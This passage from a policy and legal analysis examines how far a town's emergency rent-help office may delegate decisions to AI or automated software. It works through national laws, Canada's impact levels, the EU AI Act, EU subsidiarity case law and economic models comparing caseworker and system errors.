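Italy's Law 132 of 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), is the strictest. Under Article 14, AI may only support an administrative decision, and a person remains solely responsible for it. The most an AI system can do in any kind of case is therefore "recommend". The legal scholar Francesco Manganaro writes that the law followed a long parliamentary debate and a series of administrative court rulings. In 2019 the highest administrative court had accepted that algorithms could also play a part in discretionary decisions. The details may still change, since the Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa* accompanies a draft decree that would implement the law in public administration, among other fields.

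The countries differ most clearly on two possible refusals from the rent office, one where the software finds that the applicant's need is not "urgent" and one where it finds that their income is above a fixed limit. The steps in the table are a best reading of each law, and a national court could disagree.

| Country | What the law looks at | Need not "urgent" | Income above a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
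| Sweden | Whether the matter suits automation and is open to a full appeal | Recommend | Decide subject to appeal |
| Germany (section 35a) | Whether the rule leaves room for judgement | Recommend | Decide subject to appeal, if a legal provision permits it |
| Finland | Whether the case needs individual consideration | Recommend | Decide subject to appeal |
| France | Whether the authority controls the program and can explain it | Decide subject to appeal, if the authority has set the criteria for urgency in advance | Decide subject to appeal |
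| Italy | Whether the software is AI | Recommend | Recommend |

### Whether discretion is a usable line

There is a good reason not to automate decisions that involve discretion. Where the law gives an official a choice, somebody is supposed to make it, and a program that always answers the same way has not made it. But ordinary rules are full of small choices, and careful readers can disagree even about facts that look simple. The Swedish bill lists "given conditions" such as residence or a certain distance among the things a committee may weigh when it considers automating a type of case, but does not make clear whether they count for or against automation. Months later SKR told its members that having to assess such conditions counts against automation. If a government and its municipalities can differ over whether measuring a distance takes judgement, they are unlikely to agree on a term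 like "urgent need".

An authority can also remove discretion in order to automate. If the council resolves that eight weeks of arrears make a case urgent, the caseworker no longer has a choice and section 35a no longer bars automation. But some families with seven weeks of arrears will lose help that the caseworker would have given them. Lupita Svensson, a researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that this had happened to Swedish social assistance, where the original law gave social workers wide discretion. In her view, converting the law into code changes the nature of the aid.

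*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 social assistance cases from four Swedish municipalities, half from before the introduction of software robots and half from after. Assessments were far less generous afterwards, especially for applications outside the national benefit standard, where there is no fixed list to apply. However, the study found no significant link between the software itself and whether people qualified, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the robots from that of tighter budgets or new managers. The results do suggest that applications outside the national standard are the ones to watch.

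The line is therefore a poor label for a whole statute, but it works reasonably well for the ground of a single decision. Karlstad, another Swedish municipality, noted in the consultation that some decisions in a category may suit automation while others, based on a different part of the same provision, do not. According to the bill, national agencies commonly let the system approve applications that meet the requirements and send the rest to staff. The rent office could likewise let the software pay clear cases and perhaps refuse people whose income is over the limit, and leave every refusal for lack of urgency to a caseworker.

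To test whether a ground leaves room for discretion, the office could give two experienced caseworkers the same twenty old files and only the text of the rule. If they often reach different results and neither has made a mistake, people should decide cases on that ground. The supplier should not run this exercise, because it has an interest in the answer.

### Canada's impact levels

Allowing automation only where the law leaves no discretion ignores how much is at stake, even when the line is well drawn. It requires a person to decide a trivial matter under a vague rule, but lets a machine cut off someone's income under a precise one. Canada's federal government instead sets limits according to the stakes. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), a department must complete a questionnaire about its project before launching the system. The answers place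 the project at one of four levels, based on how far a decision could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, or the environment, and how hard the effects would be to reverse. The levels range from brief, easily reversed effects at level I to irreversible ones at level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Requirements for outside review, explanation and testing also increase with the level.

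For the rent office this would probably mean level III, since a family that has lost its flat cannot easily get it back. The same software could still pay out the money, but a person would have to decide the refusals, even under a rule as precise as an income limit.

The scoring is weaker than the idea behind it because departments answer the questions themselves and safeguards can lower the result. Impact is scored as a percentage of the maximum, and level III runs from 51 to 75. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15 per cent off its impact score. A project at 58 per cent would then drop to level II, where no person needs to make the final decision, though the harm to a family that wrongly loses help would be the same. The directive also binds only federal departments, and the levels do not depend on whose authority is being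 transferred. The scheme would apply to a Canadian town only if the town chose to adopt it, and the town would still need the five-part table to see what authority it was giving up.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act also sorts systems by stakes, but more coarsely. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The rent software would be high-risk unless it did only a narrow preparatory task and did not profile people.

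The Act places duties on the body that uses such a system as well as on the company that supplies it. Before first use, a public body must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and send the result to the supervisory authority. It must register its use in an EU database, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. It must also tell applicants that the system is making or helping to make the decision, and they can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

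These duties rule out "decide finally", because the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. A high-risk system on any of the four lower steps of the ladder can comply.

The duties also don't cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, because the Act's definition of AI leaves them out. Trelleborg's Ernst was probably one of these. A town could therefore refuse just as many families with such software and owe none of these duties, although the GDPR and national law would still apply. In its *Relazione finale CIAAR* (2026), Italy's department for regional affairs treats the AI Act, Law 132 and the GDPR as the main sources for any choice it makes about AI. A town hall would do well to check a system against the same three layers of law, because it may meet one and fail another.

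The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for benefits and the other uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A town that signs a contract now should write the duties into it, since the supplier holds most of the information the town will need.

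### Whether the ministry may impose the system

All these rules limit what the holder of a power may hand to a machine. If a ministry tries to make a town use one, the town has to look to the European Charter of Local Self-Government instead of the EU treaty. Under Article 4(4) of the Charter, the powers of local authorities should normally be full and exclusive, and a central authority may not undermine or limit them except as the law provides. Under Article 4(5), when a higher authority delegates tasks to local authorities, they should have discretion, as far as possible, to adapt the work to local conditions. Article 4(6) calls for consulting them in good time on matters that concern them directly.

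The first question for the rent office is whether emergency rent help is the town's own task or one the ministry has delegated to it. If it is the town's own, a ministry that imposes software with a fixed threshold limits the town's power and needs a law to do so. A circular or a funding condition is a weak basis, and the same complaint could have been made about the Polish labour ministry's profiles. If the task is delegated, the town can ask only for room to adapt the task.

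The Charter gives local bodies modest protection. Its phrases "normally" and "as far as possible" leave governments plenty of room, and states can decline some paragraphs, including the fifth. The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, a Council of Europe body, monitors compliance country by country but cannot strike down a law. In Sweden, however, the principle of self-government has a practical effect, since SKR takes it to mean that each municipality decides how far to use automated decisions.

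The fifth paragraph is also in tension with section 35a. A ministry that wants to automate a delegated task has a reason to remove discretion from the rule, because a law like Germany's lets a machine decide only when there is none. But under the Charter, the ministry should leave local bodies some discretion. One solution is for each council to set its own number of weeks of arrears that counts as urgent, which the software would then apply as a fixed rule in every case.

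## The EU subsidiarity test and how the Court of Justice has applied it

National law may allow the rent office to let a machine rule on an income limit, and subsidiarity is supposed to help decide whether the office should. The most developed version of subsidiarity is in EU law, which has a two-part test in the treaty, a protocol on how to apply it, and judgments going back to the 1990s. These rules don't bind a town in its dealings with its own ministry. People can still borrow the test for such cases, but in court it has hardly protected the lower level.

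### Two conditions and a duty to give reasons

Article 5(3) allows the Union to act only "if and in so far as" it passes both the necessity test and the added value test. Under the same test, a rent office that does its job well enough keeps that job even if the company's system would do it slightly better, as it would under Pius XI's version of the principle.

The words "scale or effects" in the added value test matter a lot for software. A fraud check that compares applications from fifty towns does better because of its scale, since no single town has the other towns' records. A program that adds up an applicant's income correctly would work just as well on the town's own computer with the town's own settings. That gain comes from the tool, so the town can have it without giving the ministry any authority.

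The *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity*, which the member states attached to the treaties, adds procedural requirements. The Commission must consult widely before it proposes a law and, where appropriate, consider the regional and local aspects. Each draft should contain a detailed statement on subsidiarity. The reasons for thinking that the Union can do better must rest on "qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators".

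Since 2018 the Commission has also used a standard grid of questions, developed from a model by the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians. The Committee's *Practical guide on monitoring compliance with the subsidiarity principle* (2024) gives examples. For the necessity test, officials ask whether member states acting alone can achieve the aim or already have, how the preferences of national, regional and local authorities differ, and whether the problem crosses borders and by how much. For the added value test, they look for clear benefits and economies of scale. When the Commission revises an existing law, under its own guidance it should first evaluate whether the law is still necessary. The treaty has no rule on handing powers back, and this evaluation is the closest the EU procedure comes to one.

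### What the judges accepted as reasons

In an early case, Britain asked the CJEU to annul a 1993 directive that capped the average working week at 48 hours. Britain argued, among other things, that the Council, where the national governments sit, had not properly shown that the matter had cross-border aspects which national rules could not handle, or that Community action would bring clear benefits. It did not make subsidiarity a separate ground of its case. In its 1996 judgment (C-84/94), the Court replied that the treaty made the Council responsible for raising standards of health and safety at work through harmonised minimum requirements. Once the Council had found it necessary to improve and harmonise protection, the Court held, doing so "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". The European Committee of the Regions notes that the judges did not ask for any indicators. The Court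 did strike out a sentence saying that the weekly day of rest should in principle include Sunday, but not on subsidiarity grounds. The Council had not explained what Sundays had to do with health, so the sentence fell outside the power it had relied on.

Germany's complaint about the 1994 directive on deposit guarantees (C-233/94) was narrower. The directive required every member state to have a scheme that repays savers when a bank fails, and Germany objected that it did not explain how it complied with subsidiarity. In 1997 the Court ruled that the recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, explained this sufficiently, even though the directive never referred to subsidiarity by name. The recitals mentioned savers whose money was in a branch in another country and noted that the member states had not fully achieved the desired result after an earlier Commission recommendation.

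These reasons were short but better than those in the working time case, because they included a cross-border problem and the failure of a milder measure. A ministry could make a similar case for the rent software if it first recommended faster procedures to the towns, waited a year or two and then showed that the backlog had hardly shrunk.

Vodafone (C-58/08) concerned the 2007 regulation on roaming, which capped what mobile operators could charge customers for calls abroad and what the networks could charge each other. Several operators challenged it in the English courts, arguing among other things that the retail caps breached subsidiarity. In 2010 the CJEU held that the two kinds of price depend on each other so closely that a cap on retail prices alone could have disrupted the market, and that the legislature could therefore legitimately deal with both at Community level. The advocate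 general, Miguel Poiares Maduro (an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the Court), had given a further reason for Community action, which was that national regulators have little incentive to do much about roaming because it is a small part of what their country's phone users buy.

Maduro's reason also applies well to local government. A competent lower body can still neglect people who are not its own residents. If the rent office refuses a family that then becomes homeless in the next town, that town bears much of the cost. This is an argument for some higher authority over such refusals, whether or not anyone uses software.

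In two later cases the Court relied more on the idea of interdependent aims. In C-508/13, Estonia challenged a 2013 directive that limits what governments may require small companies to put in their annual accounts. The Court reasoned in 2015 that the directive had two aims, to make accounts comparable across the EU and to spare small firms paperwork. Even if member states could cut paperwork better themselves, they would do it in different ways, and the accounts would become harder to compare. In Philip Morris (C-547/14), tobacco companies challenged the 2014 directive that banned cigarettes with flavours such as menthol. The Court answered in 2016 that even if each country could protect its people's health better alone, some would permit flavoured cigarettes and others would ban them, which would defeat the directive's other aim, a working internal market. In both cases the need for common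 rules was enough to satisfy the subsidiarity test, so the Court did not have to find that member states would do worse at cutting paperwork or protecting health.

Philip Morris sounds stricter on procedure than the 1990s cases. The Court said it had to verify whether the legislature was entitled to its conclusion "on the basis of a detailed statement". But according to the European Parliament, the Court also held that judges should look at the context and circumstances of the case as well as the wording of the act, so a brief recital can be enough if other documents support it.

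Estonia also argued that the legislature should have considered Estonia's particular situation. The Court replied that subsidiarity cannot invalidate an EU act because of one member state's situation, even if that state is ahead of the others in achieving the act's aim. If a ministry judged towns this way, a well-run rent office would lose its task because the offices around it were badly run. The Court's answer makes some sense for legislation, which normally has to apply to all member states. But a ministry can switch on a rent system in the eight towns that need it and leave the other forty-two alone, and the treaty's words "in so far as" support doing so.

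### When uniformity is the aim

The working time judgment contains a circular argument that recurs in later cases. If a law aims to make the same rules apply everywhere, national legislatures acting separately will almost certainly fail to achieve that aim, and the Union will achieve it by passing the law. The Union therefore meets both parts of the test before anyone has looked at how well the national rules work. When the Commission took Portugal to court over the rights of authors whose books public libraries lend, Portugal argued that public lending was an essentially national market of little economic weight. The Court answered in 2006 that differences in legal protection between member states were enough to affect the internal market.

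Legal scholars have long complained that this makes the test meaningless. Advocate General Ćapeta agreed with them in the first subsidiarity case brought by a national parliament. She writes in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* (2026) that harmonisation should count as a possible tool and never as the goal. The legislature should name a separate goal, such as removing a barrier to trade, establish that the barrier exists, and then show that common rules are the best way to remove it.

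Under her correction, uniform rules can still be justified. If a bank has branches in ten countries, savers may not know which scheme will repay them, and common rules would solve that problem. She objects only when a legislature notes that rules differ without saying whom the difference hurts.

A German article, *Legitimate objectives in the principle of subsidiarity under Art. 5(3) TEU*, proposes a third step before the usual two. Judges would first ask whether the chosen aim is legitimate under Article 5(3), and if it were not, the Union would lose without the judges comparing EU and national action. Ćapeta's approach rules this out. In her view, once the treaties give the Union a power, its institutions choose what to use it for, and subsidiarity concerns only whether the Union has to act to reach that goal. A complaint that the goal itself is improper belongs under the principle of conferral,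 which limits the Union to the powers the treaties give it. The two positions probably differ little in practice, because a rule that uniformity cannot be the goal already excludes the aim that causes most of the trouble.

### What has and has not stopped an EU law

The European Parliament quotes a 2021 working paper which found that the CJEU had never struck down a measure for breach of subsidiarity. That still appears to be true, and the case law Ćapeta reviewed in June 2026 is consistent with it. The one case that might have changed this is not going well for the challengers.

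That case is C-553/24, the French National Assembly's action against the EU's 2024 regulation on asylum and migration management, which obliges member states to help those under migratory pressure by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or giving other support. France's government did not want the case, but the French constitution lets 60 of the Assembly's 577 deputies start such an action, and Marine Le Pen and 87 other deputies did so, according to Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), a press release, reports that Advocate General Ćapeta advised the judges to dismiss it. She considered four of the five arguments inadmissible because they were about whether the Union had the power to act, what the scheme would cost or whether it would be useful. She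 found nothing to support the fifth, that the states could manage the arrivals more effectively themselves, alone or by cooperating.

Francesco Maiani, a law professor in Lausanne, told Courthouse News that the action was "more theatrical gesture than legal action proper". An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow it. In August 2026, eucrim's page tracking the proceedings, *Case C-553/24*, listed only the application and the Opinion, so it is worth checking for a later judgment before relying on the record of no annulments.

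Ćapeta's way of sorting the arguments is useful outside the EU too. Councillors who oppose the rent software may say that the ministry has no legal power to impose it (competence), that the town can handle its own applications (subsidiarity), or that the system collects far more data than it needs (proportionality). A town that mixes the three will probably get an answer only to the weakest.

Another of her conclusions does not transfer to towns. She compares EU action with states acting separately and dismisses the French suggestion of states cooperating among themselves, because the states created the Union to cooperate in it. Towns did not create the ministry or the software company as a way to cooperate. If twelve towns can share a pool of caseworkers or run a joint program whose settings they control, the ministry has to do better than the twelve towns working together.

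Member states have had more success with arguments about competence. Denmark asked the CJEU to annul the 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages because the treaty excludes pay from the Union's powers over social policy. In January 2025, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised the judges to annul all of it, as Agence Europe reported in *CJEU advocate general proposes annulling directive on adequate minimum wages*. On 11 November 2025 (C-19/23), the Court annulled only the list of criteria that governments had to use when setting statutory minimum wages and a rule that stopped automatic indexation from lowering those wages.

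Denmark's partial win rested on a limit the treaty sets on the Union's powers, so the judges did not have to estimate whether Denmark or the Union would better protect low-paid workers. Similarly, if a statute or contract provides that only the council may change the number of weeks of arrears that counts as urgent, a town can enforce that clause without proving that its caseworkers outperform anyone else.

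National parliaments also have a political check, known as the yellow card. Each parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. Within eight weeks of receiving a draft law, a parliament or chamber may send a reasoned opinion that the draft breaches subsidiarity. If the opinions add up to a third of all votes, or a quarter for drafts on police and criminal justice, whoever proposed the draft must review it and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it. Parliaments have reached the threshold three times, according to the European Parliament.

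| Year | Proposal | Objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A regulation on the right to strike and companies' freedom to provide services across borders ("Monti II") | 12 of 40 parliaments or chambers | The Commission withdrew it but denied any breach |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 14 chambers in 11 states | The Commission kept it, and a smaller group of states set up the office in 2017 |
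| 2016 | Revised rules on workers whom employers post to another member state | 14 chambers in 11 states | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

An orange card lets the Council or the European Parliament drop a proposal if a majority of national parliaments' votes are against it, but no proposal has drawn that many objections. The national parliaments' committees on EU affairs have asked for a lower yellow card threshold, but the Commission opposes this, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. The three yellow cards may not reflect objections on subsidiarity grounds alone, since Ćapeta cites research showing that parliaments sometimes use their opinions to criticise a proposal's content or legal basis. Still, the yellow card forces the institution that wants the power to reply, and fifty towns could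 ask a ministry for the same arrangement before it introduces a shared system.

### How closely judges should look

Jacob Öberg, a scholar of EU law, argues in *Subsidiarity as a Limit to the Exercise of EU Competences* (2017) that the Court could enforce the principle without taking over the legislature's job. Judges would examine whether the institutions had given adequate reasons and relied on relevant evidence, but leave the final comparison between levels of government to the politicians. This fits the protocol well, since a duty to support a conclusion with indicators has little effect if no court reviews them. The 2021 working paper attributes the Court's record to political bias and suggests a separate subsidiarity chamber of presidents of national constitutional courts.

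There are also good reasons for judges to show restraint. Deciding whether 27 governments or one Union would better reduce smoking, for example, requires an economic and social forecast, and judges have no special skill at that. The governments in the Council and the members of the European Parliament have usually debated the question already, and voters can remove them. Stricter review of an institution's reasons might also produce little more than longer documents, because the institution can hire people to write a more impressive justification.

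Ćapeta takes a position between the two, arguing that the Court should accept the institutions' conclusion unless it is manifestly unreasonable, but should require an explanation specific to the law and reject standard formulas. Elspeth Guild, a law professor in Liverpool, told Courthouse News that Ćapeta's examination of the evidence could become a reference point for later cases.

She applies the standard fairly leniently herself, however. She concedes that the asylum regulation's recital on subsidiarity mostly repeats the treaty's wording, and that the Commission did no impact assessment, though the European Parliament did. She also relies on a passage in which the Commission cites the need for "a common EU approach to a common problem", which comes close to the circular reasoning she has just criticised. Her best reason is her own, that no single state can oblige the others to share the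 burden, and it would also satisfy a strict judge.

The case for restraint applies to judges reviewing a legislature's choice, and it is much weaker for a council that is still deciding. A town considering an AI system has no reason to defer to the ministry or the company. It can ask for the indicators and refuse to proceed until it gets them, as Öberg would have the Court do. If someone later sues the town over its choice, a judge may reasonably show it the kind of restraint that the CJEU shows the EU's institutions.

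### The test as questions about an AI system

Most of the EU test still works when applied to local government if officials take the wording of Article 5(3) more seriously than the Court has. The questions below follow the treaty's order, starting with the aim because much of the test depends on it.

| In EU law | For a proposed AI system | At the rent office |
|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | What should get better for the people affected? State it without mentioning the system or uniformity. | Tenants who qualify get help before they lose their homes |
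| Can the member states sufficiently achieve it? | Can the local body achieve it, alone or with others, if it gets reasonable help? | Whether more staff, access to tax records or a pool shared with other towns would clear the backlog |
| Does the problem cross borders? | Do this body's decisions harm people elsewhere? | Whether refused families end up homeless in the next town |
| Can the Union do better because of scale or effects? | Does the gain depend on the higher level's scale, or would the same tool work under local control? | Whether the software does as well with the town's own thresholds |
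| How far must the Union act? | Which parts of the decision, and which step on the authority ladder, does the gain require? | Whether fetching the records ("inform") would save most of the time |
| Which indicators support the reasons? | What evidence from this place supports each answer, and who outside the project has checked it? | Figures on delays and errors for the caseworkers and the system |

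Officials should answer the second question before they look at the system's performance. If they first see how fast it is, they are likely to treat anything slower as insufficient. They also need to agree in advance on what counts as sufficient, for example a ruling within five working days and no more than a certain share of refusals overturned on appeal. The EU test gives no such figures, so the council should set them for the rent office. Measuring the two sides fairly is a separate and difficult problem, but the town cannot use the measurements without a standard.

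Answering the fourth and fifth questions will often mean dividing a decision between two bodies. The ministry may be the only body that can match applications against national tax records, but its scale does not help it judge whether a landlord will wait another week. The ministry could then do the matching while the caseworker still makes the ruling. Article 5(3) allows this division because the Union may act only as far as the gain requires, although judges have seldom had to divide a decision this finely.

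Suppose the ministry answers the first question with "consistent decisions". Fifty offices with their own caseworkers will inevitably decide some similar applications differently, so the towns fail the necessity test however well they work. One system with one set of thresholds treats identical inputs identically, so it passes the added value test even if it refuses every applicant. The figures on delays, evictions and overturned refusals cannot affect the result, and neither can hiring more caseworkers. The aim also favours moving the system up the ladder, because every caseworker override makes the decisions less consistent.

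To break the circle, the town can ask the ministry which differences it objects to and whom they harm. Some will be unjust, as when two families with the same income, arrears and landlord get different answers because one caseworker is stricter. Others will have a reason, such as landlords in one town usually waiting a month for their money while those in another go to court after a week. The ministry could then restate its aim as "applicants in the same circumstances get the same help". The towns might achieve that with written guidance, by exchanging sample files, or with software that flags unusual rulings for the caseworker to reconsider. If they tried these and the unjustified differences remained, the ministry would have a real argument under the necessity test.

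Sometimes the law requires uniformity. If parliament has given every tenant in the country a right to the same amount, a town has no authority to pay less, and the ministry can fairly treat any difference as an error. But if parliament left the matter to local councils, it accepted that towns would differ, and a ministry that aims for consistency is reopening that decision. The town should then ask which law entitles the ministry to do so before it debates which side is more consistent.

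## Comparing the system's decisions with the local body's

Applying either EU test to the rent office requires estimating how far the caseworkers' decisions and the system's decisions each are from the right answer. The necessity test compares the office's errors with the standard the council has set. The added value test compares the higher level's errors with those the office would make with reasonable help. Economists have studied since the 1940s why a centre and a local official make different kinds of errors, and their models show which quantities to measure.

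### Local facts and central records

The best-known reason to expect local people to decide better comes from Hayek's attack on central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a ship with room for more cargo. He thought a planner could not get such facts from statistics, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in location or quality. In the rent office, a record may show six weeks of arrears to a private landlord, while the caseworker knows that this landlord has just put the building up for sale.

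Hayek thought that people need to know what is happening elsewhere as well as locally. In a market, they learn this from prices. He described a choice between giving a single authority everyone's knowledge and giving people the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. The ministry can likewise gather what the caseworkers know, or send them tax and benefit records and let them decide.

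Gathering what a caseworker picks up on the telephone used to be hopeless. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI changes this in two ways. It turns know-how that people carried in their heads into data that a centre can store and copy, and it lets the centre process far more data at once. In their model, either a headquarters or N similar local managers own the assets that the local units run on. While local information cannot move, local ownership does better. Once it can, central ownership is sure to do better if

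λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α is the share of that value the manager could obtain alone, and K is the number of units whose affairs the centre can process. With 50 units and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 6 if the centre can process only 10 units, but only 1.2 if it can process all 50.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence from business. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to prescribe when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples, and the shop managers carried out the plan. A cookie chain can check such software against the day's sales, but a ministry has no comparable figure to show that a refusal was right. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons to keep some decisions local. Some facts are hard to record, such as what a person's face shows in an interview,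 rare situations provide little data to learn from, and the law may require a human decision. They expect the human advantage to narrow to ever rarer cases as AI improves.

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that know-how can also move from headquarters to local branches. Headquarters have unwritten skills too, and AI could give a single restaurant the demand forecasts that once required a large company. A small town might likewise get expert help with tax law without asking the ministry. That would make it easier for the office to pass the necessity test, if the town can obtain such tools on its own terms.

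### Formal versions of subsidiarity

The decentralisation theorem, which Wallace Oates published in 1972, is the closest thing economics has to a proof of subsidiarity. Under the theorem, if each local government provides the level of a service that is efficient for its own residents, the result is at least as efficient as any uniform level the centre could provide. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) gives two conditions for this: no economies of scale and no spillovers (effects of one place's service on people elsewhere). Suppose the most rent a town should pay is 4 weeks in one town, 6 in a second and 8 in a third. A national limit of 6 weeks would suit the second town, but it would be two weeks too high for the first and two weeks too low for the third.

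Oates's theorem assumes that a centre treats every place alike. He included uniformity in his definition of central decision-making, so he did not prove that a centre has to be uniform. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), call this common assumption a useful approximation that is not entirely realistic. It is even less realistic for software, because a ministry can load fifty different limits as easily as one. But if the ministry chooses the fifty limits, the towns still lose the power to set their own.

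Other models try to divide many services between central and local government at once. Agrawal and colleagues describe one by Janeba and Wilson (2011), which arranges public services along a line and looks for the point where central provision should take over from local provision. In that model, the drawback of local provision is that towns hold taxes down for fear of losing investment. The model leaves out who knows more about a particular case. Most models also have only two levels of government, but *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* cites an OECD survey in which 72 per cent of 135 countries had at least two levels below the national one. A software supplier adds another party.

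*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) presents a framework that expresses the rules of several levels of government as logic, checks whether a lower level's rules can lead to breaches of a higher level's, and finds the smallest changes that would prevent those breaches. It could check a council's limit against national law, but it could not determine whether the council or the ministry should set the limit.

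### A worked example

An official can't get a figure for a rent office from any of these models, but can get one from a simple model of two people's errors. Suppose each application has a true need, measured in the weeks of rent it would take to keep the household in its home. Part of that need shows up in the records the system reads, such as income and arrears. The rest depends on facts that only local staff find out, such as how long a landlord will wait. The mean squared error is the average, over many cases, of the squared difference between the estimate and the true need. Its square root is roughly the size of a typical mistake in weeks.

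Suppose the local part of the need has a variance of 3 between households. The system leaves this part out and makes other errors with a variance of 1, so its mean squared error is 3 + 1 = 4, and a typical mistake is two weeks. The caseworker considers the whole need but judges it less precisely. Her errors average zero and have a variance of 4, so her mean squared error is also 4.

Suppose the caseworker sees the system's estimate before she rules. If her errors are independent of the system's, averaging the two estimates leaves an error of (4 + 4)/4 = 2, because the errors partly cancel out. If she copies the system, the error is 4 again, and the town is paying her without any effect on the decisions.

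Then suppose landlords start filing their notices online, so the records capture most of the local part and leave a variance of only 0.5. The system's error falls to 1.5. The caseworker should now give the system about 73 per cent of the weight, and the combined error is 1/(1/4 + 1/1.5), or about 1.09.

| Who rules | Error when the records lack local facts | Error when the records hold most of them |
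|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 4 | 4 |
| System alone | 4 | 1.5 |
| Caseworker who weighs the system's advice ideally | 2 | 1.09 |
| Caseworker who copies the system | 4 | 1.5 |

Well-used advice gives the most accurate decisions in both columns, because a second independent estimate can always improve on the first. Compared with the system ruling alone, the advised caseworker's typical mistake is smaller by about four days of rent in the first column, but by little more than one day in the second. A council could reasonably decide that one day's rent does not justify her time or the family's wait. Accuracy under ideal conditions therefore never justifies a step above "recommend" in this model, though saving time and money might, and so might caseworkers using the advice badly.

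The result of the necessity test depends on the council's standard. If the council accepts a typical mistake of two weeks, the caseworker passes without help and keeps the task in both columns. On Follesdal's comparative wording, she would lose the task in the second column. If the council accepts no more than a week and a half, she fails alone but passes with advice, so she keeps the task and the system stays at "recommend". If the limit is 1.1 weeks, nobody passes until the records improve, and then only the advised caseworker passes.

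The added value test should compare the system with caseworkers who have advice. If a ministry compares it with unaided caseworkers, the system will tie in the first column and do clearly better in the second, although caseworkers with advice could do better than the system in both.

The example depends heavily on the caseworker and the system making independent errors. If both rely on the same outdated income figure, they make the same mistake and the advice cannot correct it. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, equal weighting in the first column gives an error of 3 instead of 2. Caseworkers may also enter the missing facts into the records through a form, as they did for sixteen of the questions in the Polish profiles. The staff would then still gather facts while the system made the decisions, and the error would stay at 1.5 only as long as they kept telephoning landlords.

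### Local bias

The figures so far assume that the caseworker is right on average. If she instead gives every household b weeks too little, her error when she decides alone is 4 + b², and even a small bias makes her worse than the system in the first column. If she gives the system's advice half the weight, only half of her bias reaches the decision. The combined error is then 2 + b²/4, which is lower than the system's until b exceeds 2.8 weeks. In the second column, with the weights that would be ideal for an unbiased caseworker, the limit is about 2.3 weeks. But if she still gives the system only half the weight after it has improved, a bias of 0.7 weeks is enough to make her involvement harmful.

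An average can hide a serious bias. A caseworker who gives one group two weeks too much and an equally large group two weeks too little has no bias on average, yet her error is 8. The office therefore needs to check the errors for each group.

A ministry that distrusts its caseworkers might make the decisions itself and ask them only to report the local facts. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this arrangement with delegating the decision to a better informed subordinate. He found that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Without delegation, a subordinate who wants a different outcome slants the reports, the superior discounts them, and useful facts get lost. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

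In the example, if we ignore the caseworker's other errors and assume that the ministry can believe nothing she reports, ruling without the local facts gives an error of 3. Delegating to a caseworker who always grants b weeks too many gives an error of b², which is smaller as long as b is below 1.7 weeks. If better records reduce the error from missing local facts to 0.5, that limit falls to 0.7 weeks. Better records therefore make a ministry less willing to accept caseworkers who disagree with it, even if the caseworkers have not changed.

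People seem to share more information than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a manager chose among three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted, and managers often kept the decision and relied on the workers' messages. When managers did delegate, they gave the worker fewer options as conflict became more likely. A ministry could similarly cap the weeks a caseworker may grant and leave the ruling to her. Workers in the experiment knew the situation for certain, which no caseworker does, so the results probably overstate the value of her reports.

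### Effects on neighbouring towns

If refused families end up homeless in the next town, the right amount of help is larger than the rent office thinks. Suppose counting the neighbours' costs would add m weeks to the average grant. An office that considers only its own residents then adds m² to its error, however well it judges their needs. With ideally weighted advice from a system that also ignores those costs, the office's error in the first column is 2 + m². A ministry's system that counts the neighbours' costs and decides alone has an error of 4, so it does better once m exceeds 1.4 weeks. In the second column, the threshold is 0.6 weeks.

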